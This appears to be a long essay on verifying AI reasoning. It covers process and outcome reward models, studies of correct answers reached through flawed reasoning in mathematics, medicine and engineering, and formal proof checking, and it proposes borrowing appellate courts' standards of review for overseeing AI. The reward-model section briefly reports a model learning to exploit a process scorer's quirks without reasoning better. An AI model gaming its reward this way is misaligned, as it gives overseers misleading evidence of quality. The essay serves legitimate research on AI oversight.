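An *outcome reward* is usually a single number, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes such rewards as easy to compute wherever a program can check the answer, but says they don't show which step caused a failure. If a model makes its only mistake in the seventh of ten steps, the whole solution gets a 0, including the six correct steps before it.

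A *process reward model* is a second AI model that scores each step. Developers train it on many solutions in which people have marked the steps as right or wrong, and it learns to estimate the probability that a new step is right. An *outcome reward model* learns similarly from final answers, and estimates the probability that a whole solution is correct. Developers can use either kind to pick the best of several solutions or to reward a model during training.

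To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is right. If each of ten steps has a 98% chance of being sound, the chance that the whole chain is sound is

0.98 × 0.98 × … × 0.98 = 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

If each step of an argument is 98% reliable and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 steps of a 50-step argument are correct is only 36%. To be 95% sure of a ten-step argument, a reader would need each step to be about 99.5% reliable. A long document can therefore be unreliable even if almost every sentence in it would pass a check.

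The calculation also shows where the first mistake is likely to be. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that if the error rate is the same at every step, the position of the first mistake follows a geometric distribution. Here the chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is 0.98^(*t* − 1) × 0.02. A reviewer who reads only the first five of the ten steps would reach a mistake in about half of the flawed documents.

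Multiplying gives the exact answer if each step has a 98% chance of being sound given that all the earlier ones were. If 98% is only an average across many documents, the answer depends on how the mistakes cluster. If all the mistakes fall in the same 2% of documents, 98% of the chains are sound. If no document contains more than one mistake, only 80% are. Real mistakes probably cluster somewhat, because some questions are harder than others.

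Lightman and colleagues also tried scoring each solution by its weakest step. This picked out correct solutions almost as well as multiplying the step scores (77.6% of problems solved, compared with 78.2%). But the two scores mean quite different things to a reader. A solution with ten steps at 98% each scores 82% by multiplication and 98% by its weakest step.

Flawed reasoning can still end in the right answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur et al., 2026) used GPT-4o to look for failures in the reasoning of small open models. On a set of mathematics problems, models trained to reason at length still got the right answer in 40.8% of the cases where their reasoning contained a failure, compared with 17.8% for models without this training. On a test of logical reasoning the order reversed, with 11.1% for the models trained to reason at length and 24.5% for the others.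 In some of these cases the model noticed its mistake and repaired it. But the paper also counted lucky guesses as failures, and a lucky guess is right by definition. The 82% therefore estimates how often the reasoning is sound throughout, and the final answer may well be right more often.

### Two experiments with mathematics problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback for language models. They used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers, and trained the same language model in several ways. In the most outcome-based version, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on the ones with the right final answer. In the process-based version, they trained it to imitate worked solutions written by people. Human raters then looked for mistakes in solutions that had reached the right answer,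 using 200 problems for each model.

| How the model learned | How the researchers chose among its solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a mistake in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
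| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two training methods produced nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the model that learned only from final answers reached more of its right answers through bad reasoning. The size of this gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both raters marked it, and rises to 31.7% if one rater's mark is enough.

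Uesato and colleagues deliberately picked an example of a model reasoning badly and still getting the right answer. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. An outcome check would give this solution full marks, even though it would not help a child learn the method.

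The researchers had trained the outcome reward model only to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. Unexpectedly, its scores agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, and with the actual outcomes only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not carry over to other subjects, because in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

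Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported a clear advantage for step labels. They used a stronger model, GPT-4, and harder problems, from the MATH dataset. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, marking each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopping at the first mistake. For each test problem, GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions, a reward model chose one, and the researchers checked its final answer. The process reward model's choices were right on 78.2% of the problems, and it beat the outcome reward model however many solutions they chose from. On exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics that were too recent to have been in GPT-4's training data, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and a simple majority vote 61.3%.

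These two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison wasn't fair to either. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels. Models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Outcome labels also worked better when a solution counted as correct only if the large model approved every step, probably because this excluded solutions that reached the right answer by a wrong route.

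The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Uesato and colleagues trained their process reward model on fewer than 10,000 step labels, about one-eightieth as many as Lightman and colleagues used. In the smaller OpenAI experiment, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, which fits the earlier result. The advantage of step labels appeared as their number grew. The papers also measured different things. Lightman and colleagues graded solutions only by their final answers, so their results don't show how often a right answer rested on bad reasoning. They also used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train GPT-4 to write better ones.

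We can't learn much from either experiment about reviewers who don't know the answer. Lightman's labellers could see the correct final answer to each problem. Most of the solutions they read had reached the wrong answer despite a high rating from the reward model, so the labellers usually knew there was a mistake to find. The researchers estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Checking the final answers identified the flawed solutions, and people then located the flaws. A hospital can't divide the work this way when it has one memo and no answer key.

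The process reward model also missed some persuasive mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the probability that both bags end up with the same contents. GPT-4 reasoned that five colours give five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, out of 30 possible exchanges, and answered 1/6. The reward model accepted this step, but Bob then has two balls of the colour Alice moved and can return either one, so the answer is 1/3.

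### Using both rewards

Outcome rewards are now common in training for mathematics and coding, and the problem that Uesato and colleagues described has persisted. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model. Claude judged that 26% of the solutions with the right answer contained flawed reasoning. In one example from their training data, the task is to find a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution begins by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest, which provides almost no information because 3 grams and 8 grams wouldn't balance even if every coin were genuine. It still arrives at the correct minimum of two weighings.

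Ye and colleagues express the problem in a formula. Let α be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, and ε the chance that a flawed solution happens to reach the right answer. If sound solutions always succeed, the average outcome reward is

α + ε(1 − α)

With α at 82% and ε at 40%, the model earns the reward 89% of the time, and about one in twelve of the rewarded solutions is flawed. Training then reinforces those flawed solutions along with the sound ones.

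One remedy is to add the step scores to the outcome reward, but these scores come from a process reward model, which is itself a fallible AI model. *VeriGate* (2026) describes how a model trained directly on the scores can learn to exploit the scorer's quirks without reasoning any better. Ye and colleagues add that process reward models usually learn from a fixed set of solutions, so their scores become less reliable as the model in training starts to write solutions unlike those.

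Ye and colleagues' own method uses the step scores only to decide which solutions the model learns from. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the method separates those with correct answers from those with wrong ones. Among the correct solutions, it keeps those with the highest average step scores. It then trains the model on the remaining solutions with the ordinary outcome reward, so a high step score earns no reward by itself. The researchers report better final answers and better reasoning than with the alternatives they tested.

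The filter is fairly weak, though. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the solutions with right answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if half had been discarded at random. By these figures, the share of flawed solutions among those with right answers fell from 26% to about 18%.

Other researchers try to get step scores without collecting step labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels, and RL Tango, which trains the model and its step checker together using only outcome rewards. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* explains why this might work. If a checking model is rewarded only for correctly predicting whether a solution's answer is right, it will predict better by first examining the steps accurately, so the reward also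 strengthens its checking of steps. This also explains Uesato's surprising result. But the method still needs many problems with known answers, and it depends on bad steps leading to bad answers. Neither condition holds very well for policy advice and long-range forecasts, which were Ought's reason for preferring process.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids AI judges by having a program check each step against declared input and output types. The model can't sway this check with persuasive wording, but the check covers only the step's form. The hospital memo's multiplication would probably pass, since it takes a number of patients and a rate and returns a number of admissions.

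It is less clear how well step scoring works outside mathematics. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that even in mathematics, process reward models do poorly on problems harder than those they were trained on, and do worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step. Researchers have begun to build versions for other fields. *BioPRM* (2026) judges each step of a biological protocol, names the type of error, and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol. The paper also cites similar models for science and medicine.

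### Right answers and bad reasoning in medicine and engineering

In mathematics, a right answer is fairly good evidence of right steps, because there are many possible answers and bad reasoning seldom leads to the correct one. A diagnosis is often a choice between two or three possibilities, so bad reasoning is much more likely to reach the correct one by luck.

Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, asked six models whether patients at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India, had rheumatoid arthritis. The best set-up was right about 95% of the time, but specialists who read the models' explanations judged nearly 68% of the reasoning incorrect. The specialists rated explanations for only ten patients, and the models were already old when the study appeared. The 68% probably also includes explanations with minor flaws, because the specialists rated an average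 of 30% of explanations fully correct across the eight GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash set-ups that the paper reports in detail. If minor flaws are acceptable, 40% to 60% of Gemini's explanations pass, depending on the set-up.

The overall accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because about 85% of the patients in the dataset had the disease. A program that always answered "rheumatoid arthritis" would have been right just as often. The ten cases in which the specialists read the explanations are better evidence, because only half of those patients had the disease. GPT-4o diagnosed nine or ten of them correctly in every set-up, but never gave more than four fully correct explanations. It seems to have used information in the patients' records that its explanations didn't describe accurately.

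In a larger test with newer models, the same group gave six models 50 new cases each and had three clinicians rate the explanations (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons*). DeepSeek R1 made the most accurate diagnoses, with 82% correct, but only 28 of its 50 explanations were correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most correct explanations, 36, and QwQ gave the fewest, six. In this dataset, 84% of the patients had the disease. If the 50 cases had a similar mix, always diagnosing the disease would have been at least as accurate as any of the models, and an outcome check that reported only "82% correct" would not have shown this.

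epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) summarises a broader study of 21 models that supports the same conclusion. The models did relatively well at the final diagnosis but consistently struggled with the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor who sees only the final diagnosis wouldn't learn if the model had failed to consider a dangerous alternative.

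Engineering problems are a better test because many of their intermediate steps have exact values. The 2026 version of *ENGTRACE*, by Gull, Safder and colleagues, contains 150 templates for exam-style problems in five branches of engineering. Each template is a short program that generates a problem, such as finding the volume of a chemical reactor, and calculates the final answer and every intermediate quantity. The researchers could therefore check a model's working automatically, by looking for the intermediate values and redoing any arithmetic the model showed. They tested 11 models, including several from 2026, on 15 versions of each problem.

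The best models were hard to tell apart by their final answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 99%, but the arithmetic check flagged a wrong calculation in 14.3% of Claude's correct answers and only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate, at 23.2%. These rates differ partly because some models show more of their working. The check could parse about ten calculations in a typical Qwen response, five in Claude's and three in DeepSeek's. A flagged error can be as small as a wrongly rounded last digit. An expert reviewed 189 of the flags and confirmed 171 as real errors.

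Arithmetic is the easy part of the working to check. Experts went through 300 responses from other models step by step. The automatic checks, with help from an AI judge, found only 36% of the flawed steps that the experts marked in responses with correct answers. In another test, the researchers planted 60 misstated engineering rules in the working behind correct answers. The checks that didn't use an AI judge flagged none of them, and none of the four AI judges recognised more than about a third. The reported rates of flawed reasoning behind correct answers are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the true rates.

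EngTrace also supports part of the case for judging results. The wrong answers of the four weakest models still contained about half of the correct intermediate values, and experts traced most wrong answers to calculation errors. Grading these responses mainly on method would have given substantial credit to answers that no engineer could use. A model that takes a valid shortcut also loses marks for the intermediate values it skips, because responses are scored against the values in the template's own solution.

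### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof states the claim and the argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the assumptions or earlier steps. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* gives a small example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A. The proof assumes A and then B. A is still true, so B implies A. The program can confirm this without using the meanings of A and B. How persuasive a step sounds has no effect on the check, so the program would have rejected the mistake about the coloured balls.

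The hospital memo could still pass Lean's check if its author stated the assumption that the drug prevents the same number of admissions per head at every age. Lean would confirm the figure of 80 without testing that assumption, though a reader could now at least see it.

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) propose a scale for reporting how thoroughly someone has checked an AI-assisted proof. They wrote the scale for information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, but it would suit other fields.

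| Level | Who has checked the whole argument |
|---|---|
| A-0 | Nobody |
| A-1 | The authors, or collaborators who helped to develop it |
| A-2 | A qualified expert who had no part in producing it |
| A-3 | Lean or another proof assistant |

Numerical work has its own grades. N-0 means that the result doesn't depend on any computation. N-1 covers ordinary evidence such as simulations and plots. N-2 means that the work includes a rigorous certificate, such as a calculation in exact arithmetic, and N-3 means that someone has independently reproduced the certificate or formally verified it.

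Tian and Narayanan keep the scales separate because many proofs first reduce a theorem to a finite calculation and then carry out the calculation. A perfect calculation proves nothing about the theorem if the reduction is wrong, so they judge a result by its weakest essential link. Similarly, the hospital memo's multiplication is exact and would earn N-2, but nobody has checked whether 2,000 was the right number to multiply.

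Even at A-3, someone has to confirm that the formal claim is the one the paper describes. Tian and Narayanan warn that this can be difficult, and that the libraries of earlier definitions and results that a Lean proof depends on may hide problems. The formal proof also does not cover claims that appear only in the paper's text. An outside expert at A-2 might miss a subtle gap that Lean would catch, but might also notice that the authors had proved a slightly different theorem from the one they announced, so a reader of an important proof would reasonably want both checks.

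Most expert writing is in ordinary language, so a program can check it only after someone has translated it into a formal language. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, tried this on logic puzzles that people had already solved step by step, noting which premises or earlier steps each conclusion relied on. In one puzzle, the premises include that every monitor in a lab is cheaper than its original price and that every monitor cheaper than its original price has a resolution of 1080p. A solver concluded that a particular monitor in the lab has a resolution of 1080p. That conclusion follows from the premises, even though the second premise is absurd as a fact about monitors.

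An AI model, o3-mini, translated each conclusion into formal logic, and a program called Z3 tested whether the conclusion followed from the premises the solver had cited. Z3 looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If there is none, the conclusion follows. Contradictory premises would pass every such test, since no situation makes them all true, so Ansari and Liza checked for contradictions separately.

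Only 202 of the 386 solutions passed in full. Of the 230 individual steps that failed, 191 did follow once Z3 could use all of the puzzle's premises, so the solver had usually reasoned well but cited too little. Ansari and Liza checked the other 39 by hand and found 21 errors of reasoning, 11 errors in the translation, and seven errors in the dataset's own annotations. Fewer than one in ten of the failed steps therefore contained a human reasoning error. These puzzles were short and stated all their premises, whereas a medical memo leaves far more unsaid, so a strict checker would probably flag missing premises even more often. Some of those warnings would be useful, since the hospital memo's real fault was a missing premise that nobody could support.

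Steps that pass can also contain translation errors. Ansari and Liza randomly sampled 50 steps that Z3 had accepted and compared each formula with the original sentence. In four of them the formula didn't match, so Z3 had confirmed something other than what the person wrote.

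## The case for matching scrutiny to the type of question, as appellate courts do

Checking every step of a document takes more time than most reviewers have, and the result often comes too late to help. Appellate courts have a similar problem. They review long decisions by other people, seldom learn for certain what happened, and have other cases waiting. Judges in the United States deal with this by reviewing some types of question more closely than others.

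### Trials, appeals and three standards

Most federal lawsuits begin in a district court, where a single judge runs the trial. Witnesses testify, and a jury (or the judge, if there is no jury) decides what happened. The judge decides what the law is. The losing side can appeal to a court of appeals, where a panel of judges, usually three, reads the trial record and hears the lawyers argue but doesn't hear the witnesses again. The Supreme Court chooses a small number of further appeals to hear. When a higher court rules on a point of federal law, the courts below it must follow that ruling in later cases.

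A standard of review sets how much an appellate court defers to the decision it is reviewing. The law firm Bona Law, quoting a 1988 Supreme Court decision, lists three basic standards, one each for questions of law, questions of fact and matters of discretion.

Appellate courts review questions of law *de novo*, deciding them afresh without deference to the trial judge. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Salve Regina College v. Russell* (1991). A Rhode Island college had asked a nursing student to withdraw because she hadn't lost weight at the rate she had agreed to. She sued, and the trial judge had to predict whether the state's highest court would let her win if she had kept most of the agreement. He thought it would, partly because 18½ years as a state judge had given him "a feel" for what that court would do. The jury found for her, and the court of appeals deferred to the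 judge's view of state law. The Supreme Court held that the court of appeals should have decided the point for itself. It could learn from the trial judge's analysis, but it couldn't rely on intuitions he was unable to explain.

Appellate courts review a judge's findings of fact for clear error. Suppose two witnesses disagree about whether a traffic light was red, and the judge believes the one who says it was. The appellate court can overturn that finding only if all the evidence leaves it with a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. Appellate courts defer even more to juries, upholding any finding that reasonable people could have reached.

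The last standard, *abuse of discretion*, covers how a judge manages a case and most rulings on what evidence to admit, including expert testimony. A judge might refuse to give a lawyer two more weeks to prepare, or exclude a gruesome photograph that would upset the jury but add little information. An appellate court will overturn such a choice if it was unreasonable, but not merely because the appellate judges would have chosen differently.

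A single appeal can involve all three standards. According to the study site Varsity Tutors, the standard depends on the type of decision being challenged, whatever the lawsuit is about. A contract dispute and a civil rights case can raise the same kinds of question.

### Two reasonable readings of the evidence

Under the current wording of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 52(a)(6), as reproduced by CustomsMobile, an appellate court must not set aside findings of fact "unless clearly erroneous" and must give due regard to the trial court's opportunity to judge the witnesses' credibility. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985) shows how far appellate courts must defer to trial judges under this rule.

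In 1975 Bessemer City, North Carolina, was hiring a recreation director. Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, was the only woman among eight applicants. The four men on the selection committee voted for a 24-year-old man who had just earned a degree in physical education, and the one woman voted for Anderson. After a two-day trial, the judge found that Anderson's broader experience made her the better candidate and that the city had rejected her because she was a woman. The court of appeals read the same record, concluded that the job was mainly about athletics, and decided that the man was better qualified.

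The Supreme Court thought both readings were plausible and would have let either stand if a trial judge had adopted it. It held that where the evidence permits two views, "the factfinder's choice between them cannot be clearly erroneous". The court of appeals therefore had no right to reverse, even if it was sure it would have weighed the evidence differently.

The judges also disagreed about a committee member's remark. Anderson said the committee had asked only her how her spouse felt about her taking the job. The woman on the committee supported Anderson, but admitted telling the successful candidate something like "your new bride won't mind". The trial judge took this as a joke, while the court of appeals took it as evidence that the committee had asked men the same question. The Supreme Court said nobody could tell from the transcript which reading was right, but the witness's tone of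 voice might have made it clear to anyone in the courtroom.

Even when a trial judge says a finding rests on a witness's apparent honesty, an appellate court may find clear error if a document contradicts the witness or the story makes no sense.

Deference still requires careful review. Justice Powell agreed with the result in *Anderson*, but worried that overburdened courts would treat it as permission to skim. The court of appeals had erred by overturning a finding that could fairly have gone either way, and he didn't want anyone to think its mistake was reviewing the entire record meticulously. A standard of review sets how sure appellate judges must be before they change an answer, not how much they should read.

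### A retired surgeon and a $5,000 debt

*Mixed questions* involve both law and fact because they concern whether the established facts satisfy a legal test. The Supreme Court set out its current approach to them in *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018).

Lakeridge, a bankrupt company, owed more than $10 million to U.S. Bank and $2.76 million to its parent company, MBP. It proposed a reorganisation plan that would leave both creditors worse off, and the bank rejected it. A court could approve the plan over the bank's objection only if another affected group of creditors agreed, and the consent of an "insider" didn't count. As the parent company, MBP was plainly an insider. Kathleen Bartlett, an MBP board member, then offered MBP's claim to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon, for $5,000. Rabkin bought it and consented to the plan. The bank argued that he was an insider too,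 because he and Bartlett were in a romantic relationship.

The bankruptcy judge had to answer three questions to decide whether Rabkin was an insider, and the Supreme Court considered how an appellate court should review each of them:

1. **What is the legal test?** The court of appeals treated someone as an insider only if their relationship with the company was as close as that of the insiders listed in the statute, and if they had also made the deal at less than arm's length. The choice of test is a question of law, which appellate courts review de novo.
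2. **What are the basic facts?** These are facts about who did what, when, where, how and why. The bankruptcy judge found that Rabkin and Bartlett lived apart, kept their finances separate, and that he had bought the claim as a speculative investment. Appellate courts review such findings for clear error.
3. **Do the facts meet the test?** An arm's-length deal is one that two people make as though they were strangers. The judge had to decide whether Rabkin's purchase was such a deal. This was the mixed question, and the parties disagreed about how to review it.

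The bank wanted de novo review because the test was so general that applying it would mean developing the law. Lakeridge wanted clear-error review because the answer depended on the details of one transaction. The Supreme Court accepted that some mixed questions require a judge to work out what a broad legal standard means, in a way that will guide later cases, while others require weighing evidence about particular people and events. The standard of review therefore depends on whether the question involves "primarily legal or factual work".

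To classify the question about Rabkin, the Court considered how much factual and legal work it involved. The factual work was considerable, since the bankruptcy judge had to consider many details of the relationship and the purchase together. That judge had heard the witnesses and knew the record best. There was almost no legal work, because courts had used the idea of an arm's-length deal for decades without needing to elaborate on it. A fresh appellate decision would have given other judges very little guidance. The Court unanimously chose clear-error review.

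In such cases, appellate courts can still correct a judge who misunderstands what "arm's length" means or invents a new test for it, and they can refine the concept if bankruptcy judges start to apply it inconsistently.

The justices agreed on the standard of review, but not all of them were happy with the answer. Justice Kennedy thought there was some room to doubt the bankruptcy judge's finding, since MBP hadn't offered its claim to anyone who might have paid more. Justice Sotomayor, writing for four justices, questioned the legal test itself. The insiders listed in the statute count as insiders even when they make a fair deal, so she didn't see why a fair deal should automatically mean that someone like Rabkin isn't one. She also pointed out that a different test might require more legal analysis and so call for a different standard of review, which means that how a court frames a question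 can affect how closely the answer is checked.

Scholars have long criticised the boundary between law and fact (Steinman, 2024). Newman (2026), in *Not Shaken, Not Stirred*, traces a century of inconsistent Supreme Court decisions on mixed questions of law and fact. Language in a 2024 case seemed to depart from the *Lakeridge* approach, but the Court reaffirmed that approach in 2025. Newman, a federal appellate judge, doubts that the amount of factual work should matter so much. Applying a broad standard to particular facts gives the standard a more definite meaning, which seems to him like legal work however many facts are involved.

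### Why courts defer on some questions

The most familiar reason for one court to defer to another is that the other may be better placed to answer the question. A trial judge sees the witnesses and becomes good at finding facts after years of doing it. On questions of law, the appellate court has the advantage. *Salve Regina* describes trial judges working alone and at speed, often without thorough legal research from the lawyers. On appeal, the facts are settled, the lawyers have refined their legal arguments, and several judges can discuss the point.

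A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question of fact a trial judge is right 90% of the time, and an appellate panel working from the transcript is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They will disagree in two situations:

- The trial judge is right and the panel is wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases.
- The trial judge is wrong and the panel is right: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of cases.

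When the trial judge and the panel disagree, the trial judge is right 18 times out of 26, or 69% of the time. A panel that overturned every finding it disagreed with would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. If both were right 90% of the time, replacing one answer with the other would make no difference on average. The panel can improve accuracy only by picking out the cases where the trial judge's mistake is unusually clear, which is roughly what it must do under clear-error review.

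Another reason is to avoid duplicating work. In *Anderson*, the Supreme Court said that repeating the trial judge's work would probably add very little accuracy at "a huge cost in diversion of judicial resources". It would also burden the parties, who have already put their effort into persuading one judge of their version of events. The Court thought it too much to make them persuade three more.

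Courts also want the same law to apply to everyone. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, explains what would happen if appellate courts deferred to trial judges on questions of law. If the appellate decisions set no precedent, the rule would stay unsettled and trial judges could keep applying different ones. If the decisions did set a precedent, the first trial judge to reach a question would in effect decide it for everyone else. Deferring to a finding that a traffic light was red creates no such problem because that finding governs no other case.

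Uniformity can outweigh the other reasons. Whether police had good enough grounds for a search depends heavily on the particular facts, but appellate courts review it de novo. *Lakeridge* attributes this exception to the courts' role in defining the limits of constitutional standards case by case. Newman suggests that the importance of a clear rule may explain much of the wider pattern too. Police officers need to know in advance what they may do. Courts usually leave negligence to the jury, by contrast, because nobody could write a precise rule for every way of being careless.

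### Fact and law, source and inference

Appellate courts defer on findings of fact, including inferences about facts. Their distinction between fact and law therefore differs from the earlier distinction between checking an AI's sources and checking its reasoning. A reviewer who trusted an AI's reports of its sources but examined all its inferences afresh would not be following the courts' approach.

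The U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Duberstein* (1960) is a clear example. Duberstein, who ran a metal company, had given a business contact the names of potential customers. The names proved so useful that the contact's company sent him a Cadillac. Duberstein already had a Cadillac and an Oldsmobile, and said he hadn't expected any payment. The company deducted the car as a business expense, but Duberstein didn't pay income tax on it because he regarded it as a gift.

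There was little dispute about these events, but the company's reason for giving him the car was contested. The reason mattered because a gift for tax purposes has to come from "detached and disinterested generosity" or a similar motive. The Tax Court inferred that the car was payment for his help, although no document or witness established this directly and the parties themselves had called the car a present. The Supreme Court still reviewed the inference only for clear error, and let it stand. A later opinion, which Tax Notes reproduces, separates the steps. The trial court first finds what happened and then infers the main reason for the payment, and an appellate court defers on both.

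In *Anderson*, the Supreme Court said that clear-error review applies even when a finding depends on documents or on inferences from other facts, rather than on a witness's credibility. This was controversial because an appellate judge can read a document as well as a trial judge can. Several courts of appeals had claimed the right to decide such questions afresh, and Justice Blackmun refused to join this part of the opinion because the case didn't require the Court to settle the issue. An amendment to Rule 52 later that year expressly extended the clear-error standard to documentary evidence. In 1986 the Fifth Circuit, one of the courts of appeals, noted that its decisions giving less deference on a purely written record predated the amendment.

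*Fanning v. Conley* has both features. A company had paid the widow of one of its directors, and she claimed that the payment was a gift. The trial judge worked entirely from documents and written testimony. The parties agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what to infer from them. The judge inferred that the company had acted out of generosity, admiration and respect, and the court of appeals affirmed.

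The opposite mistake is also possible. Deciding what a statute or precedent means largely involves reading a source, and appellate courts do that de novo. A reviewer who opens a case cited in a legal memo to see whether it contains the stated rule is doing a support check, but a court would treat the same question as one of law and give the memo's answer no deference.

A reviewer can defer to an inference only if someone has explained it. The Supreme Court decided Duberstein's case together with another, about $20,000 that a church's property company paid to a departing manager named Stanton. The trial judge had found that the payment was a "gift" and said almost nothing else. Five justices thought this inadequate because they couldn't tell what legal standard he had applied or which facts he thought mattered, so the case went back to him for proper findings.

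Deference can also produce inconsistent results. The government had asked the Court for a simpler test, which would define a gift as a transfer made for personal rather than business reasons. The Court declined and left the question to each trial court's experience of human behaviour. Justice Frankfurter objected that experience varies, so taxpayers in similar positions would get different answers. The majority accepted that the result would be untidy and said that Congress could write a more precise rule.

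### A version for AI

A good version of the proposal for AI oversight would therefore use the courts' reasons for varying scrutiny without adopting their labels for types of question. Before checking anything, the reviewer would divide the document into separate questions and consider, for each one, who is better placed to answer it, how much work it would take to answer it again, and whether the answer will affect other documents.

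The reviewer would decide afresh any question about standards, such as what counts as enough evidence, which definition to use or when a method is appropriate. The reviewer would defer to findings particular to the document, including inferences, if the AI had explained them. That would mean looking at the evidence but changing the answer only if firmly convinced it was wrong. Choices about how to organise the work would stand unless they were unreasonable. If the AI gave a conclusion without explaining how it reached it, the reviewer would send it back, as the Supreme Court did with Stanton's case.

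Two advantages seem important. First, the closest scrutiny goes to answers that people can reuse. If a hospital reviews 50 memos a year, a decision about when a trial's results apply to other kinds of patients could improve many of those memos, whereas recounting the patients in one memo improves only that memo. Second, sound work gets some protection from reviewers' mistakes, such as the false alarms in Verma's tests of AI citation checkers. Reviewers who must be firmly convinced of an error before changing anything will introduce fewer mistakes, but they will also let more of the AI's errors through. How much deference an AI deserves depends on whether the courts' reasons for deferring apply to it, and critics doubt that all of them do.

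An experiment on court work gives some support to matching scrutiny to the type of question. When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the other side by default, but it should first check that the claim meets certain legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that assesses a case against each requirement and cites the documents behind its recommendation. They tested it with 66 law students. The assistant helped most on requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents, where it reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The value of its help therefore varied with the question, even within one kind of case. But the experiment didn't compare different levels of deference to the AI.

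*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes basing deference on an AI system's record instead of the type of question it was asked to decide. The paper starts from the view that judges lack the expertise to assess an AI's reasoning. A court reviewing a government agency's decision would therefore ask whether the agency had tested the system, kept records of its performance and changes, and obtained independent verification that it met auditing standards. If so, the court would presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable. A reviewer could combine the two approaches, for example by deferring on factual findings only when the system has passed an audit on similar findings.

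### Sorting the claims in the hospital memo

The hospital memo contains questions of every kind:

| Question | Nearest equivalent in court | Review |
|---|---|---|
| What must a memo show before it applies a trial's result to patients outside the trial? | Law | Decide afresh, and use the answer for later memos |
| Did admissions among over-65s fall from 10% to 6%? | Basic fact | Accept unless the trial report clearly contradicts it |
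| How many of the 2,000 patients are over 65? | Basic fact | Check the records, which the hospital knows better than the model does |
| Does the evidence about younger patients meet the hospital's requirement? | Mixed question | Defer if the answer depends mostly on medical detail and the memo explains it |
| How should the memo present its findings, and in what order? | Discretion | Accept unless the choice is unreasonable |

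The first question is the most important, and the memo doesn't mention it. Suppose the reviewer decides that a memo may apply a trial's result to other patients only if it says it is doing so and gives evidence that the effect carries over. The reviewer can then reject the figure of 80 without knowing how well the drug works in younger patients, because the memo gives no such evidence.

The memo would probably fail clear-error review too. It contains no evidence about younger patients for a reviewer to weigh and no explanation to defer to, so the reviewer would return it and ask for an explanation.

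There is also a case for reviewing the medical assumption itself afresh. Every hospital with younger patients needs to know whether the drug works as well in them. Courts distinguish broad facts like this from facts about the parties to a case. The dominant view among appellate courts has been that they should review broad facts afresh, or de novo, although their practice has been inconsistent.

Suppose the model revises the memo. One version counts only the older patients and gives a figure of 20 avoided admissions. Another adds good evidence about the younger ones and gives 32. If the evidence reasonably supports either figure, a reviewer who followed *Anderson* would let the 32 stand, even if caution made them prefer 20.

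## How courts check the step from evidence to conclusion

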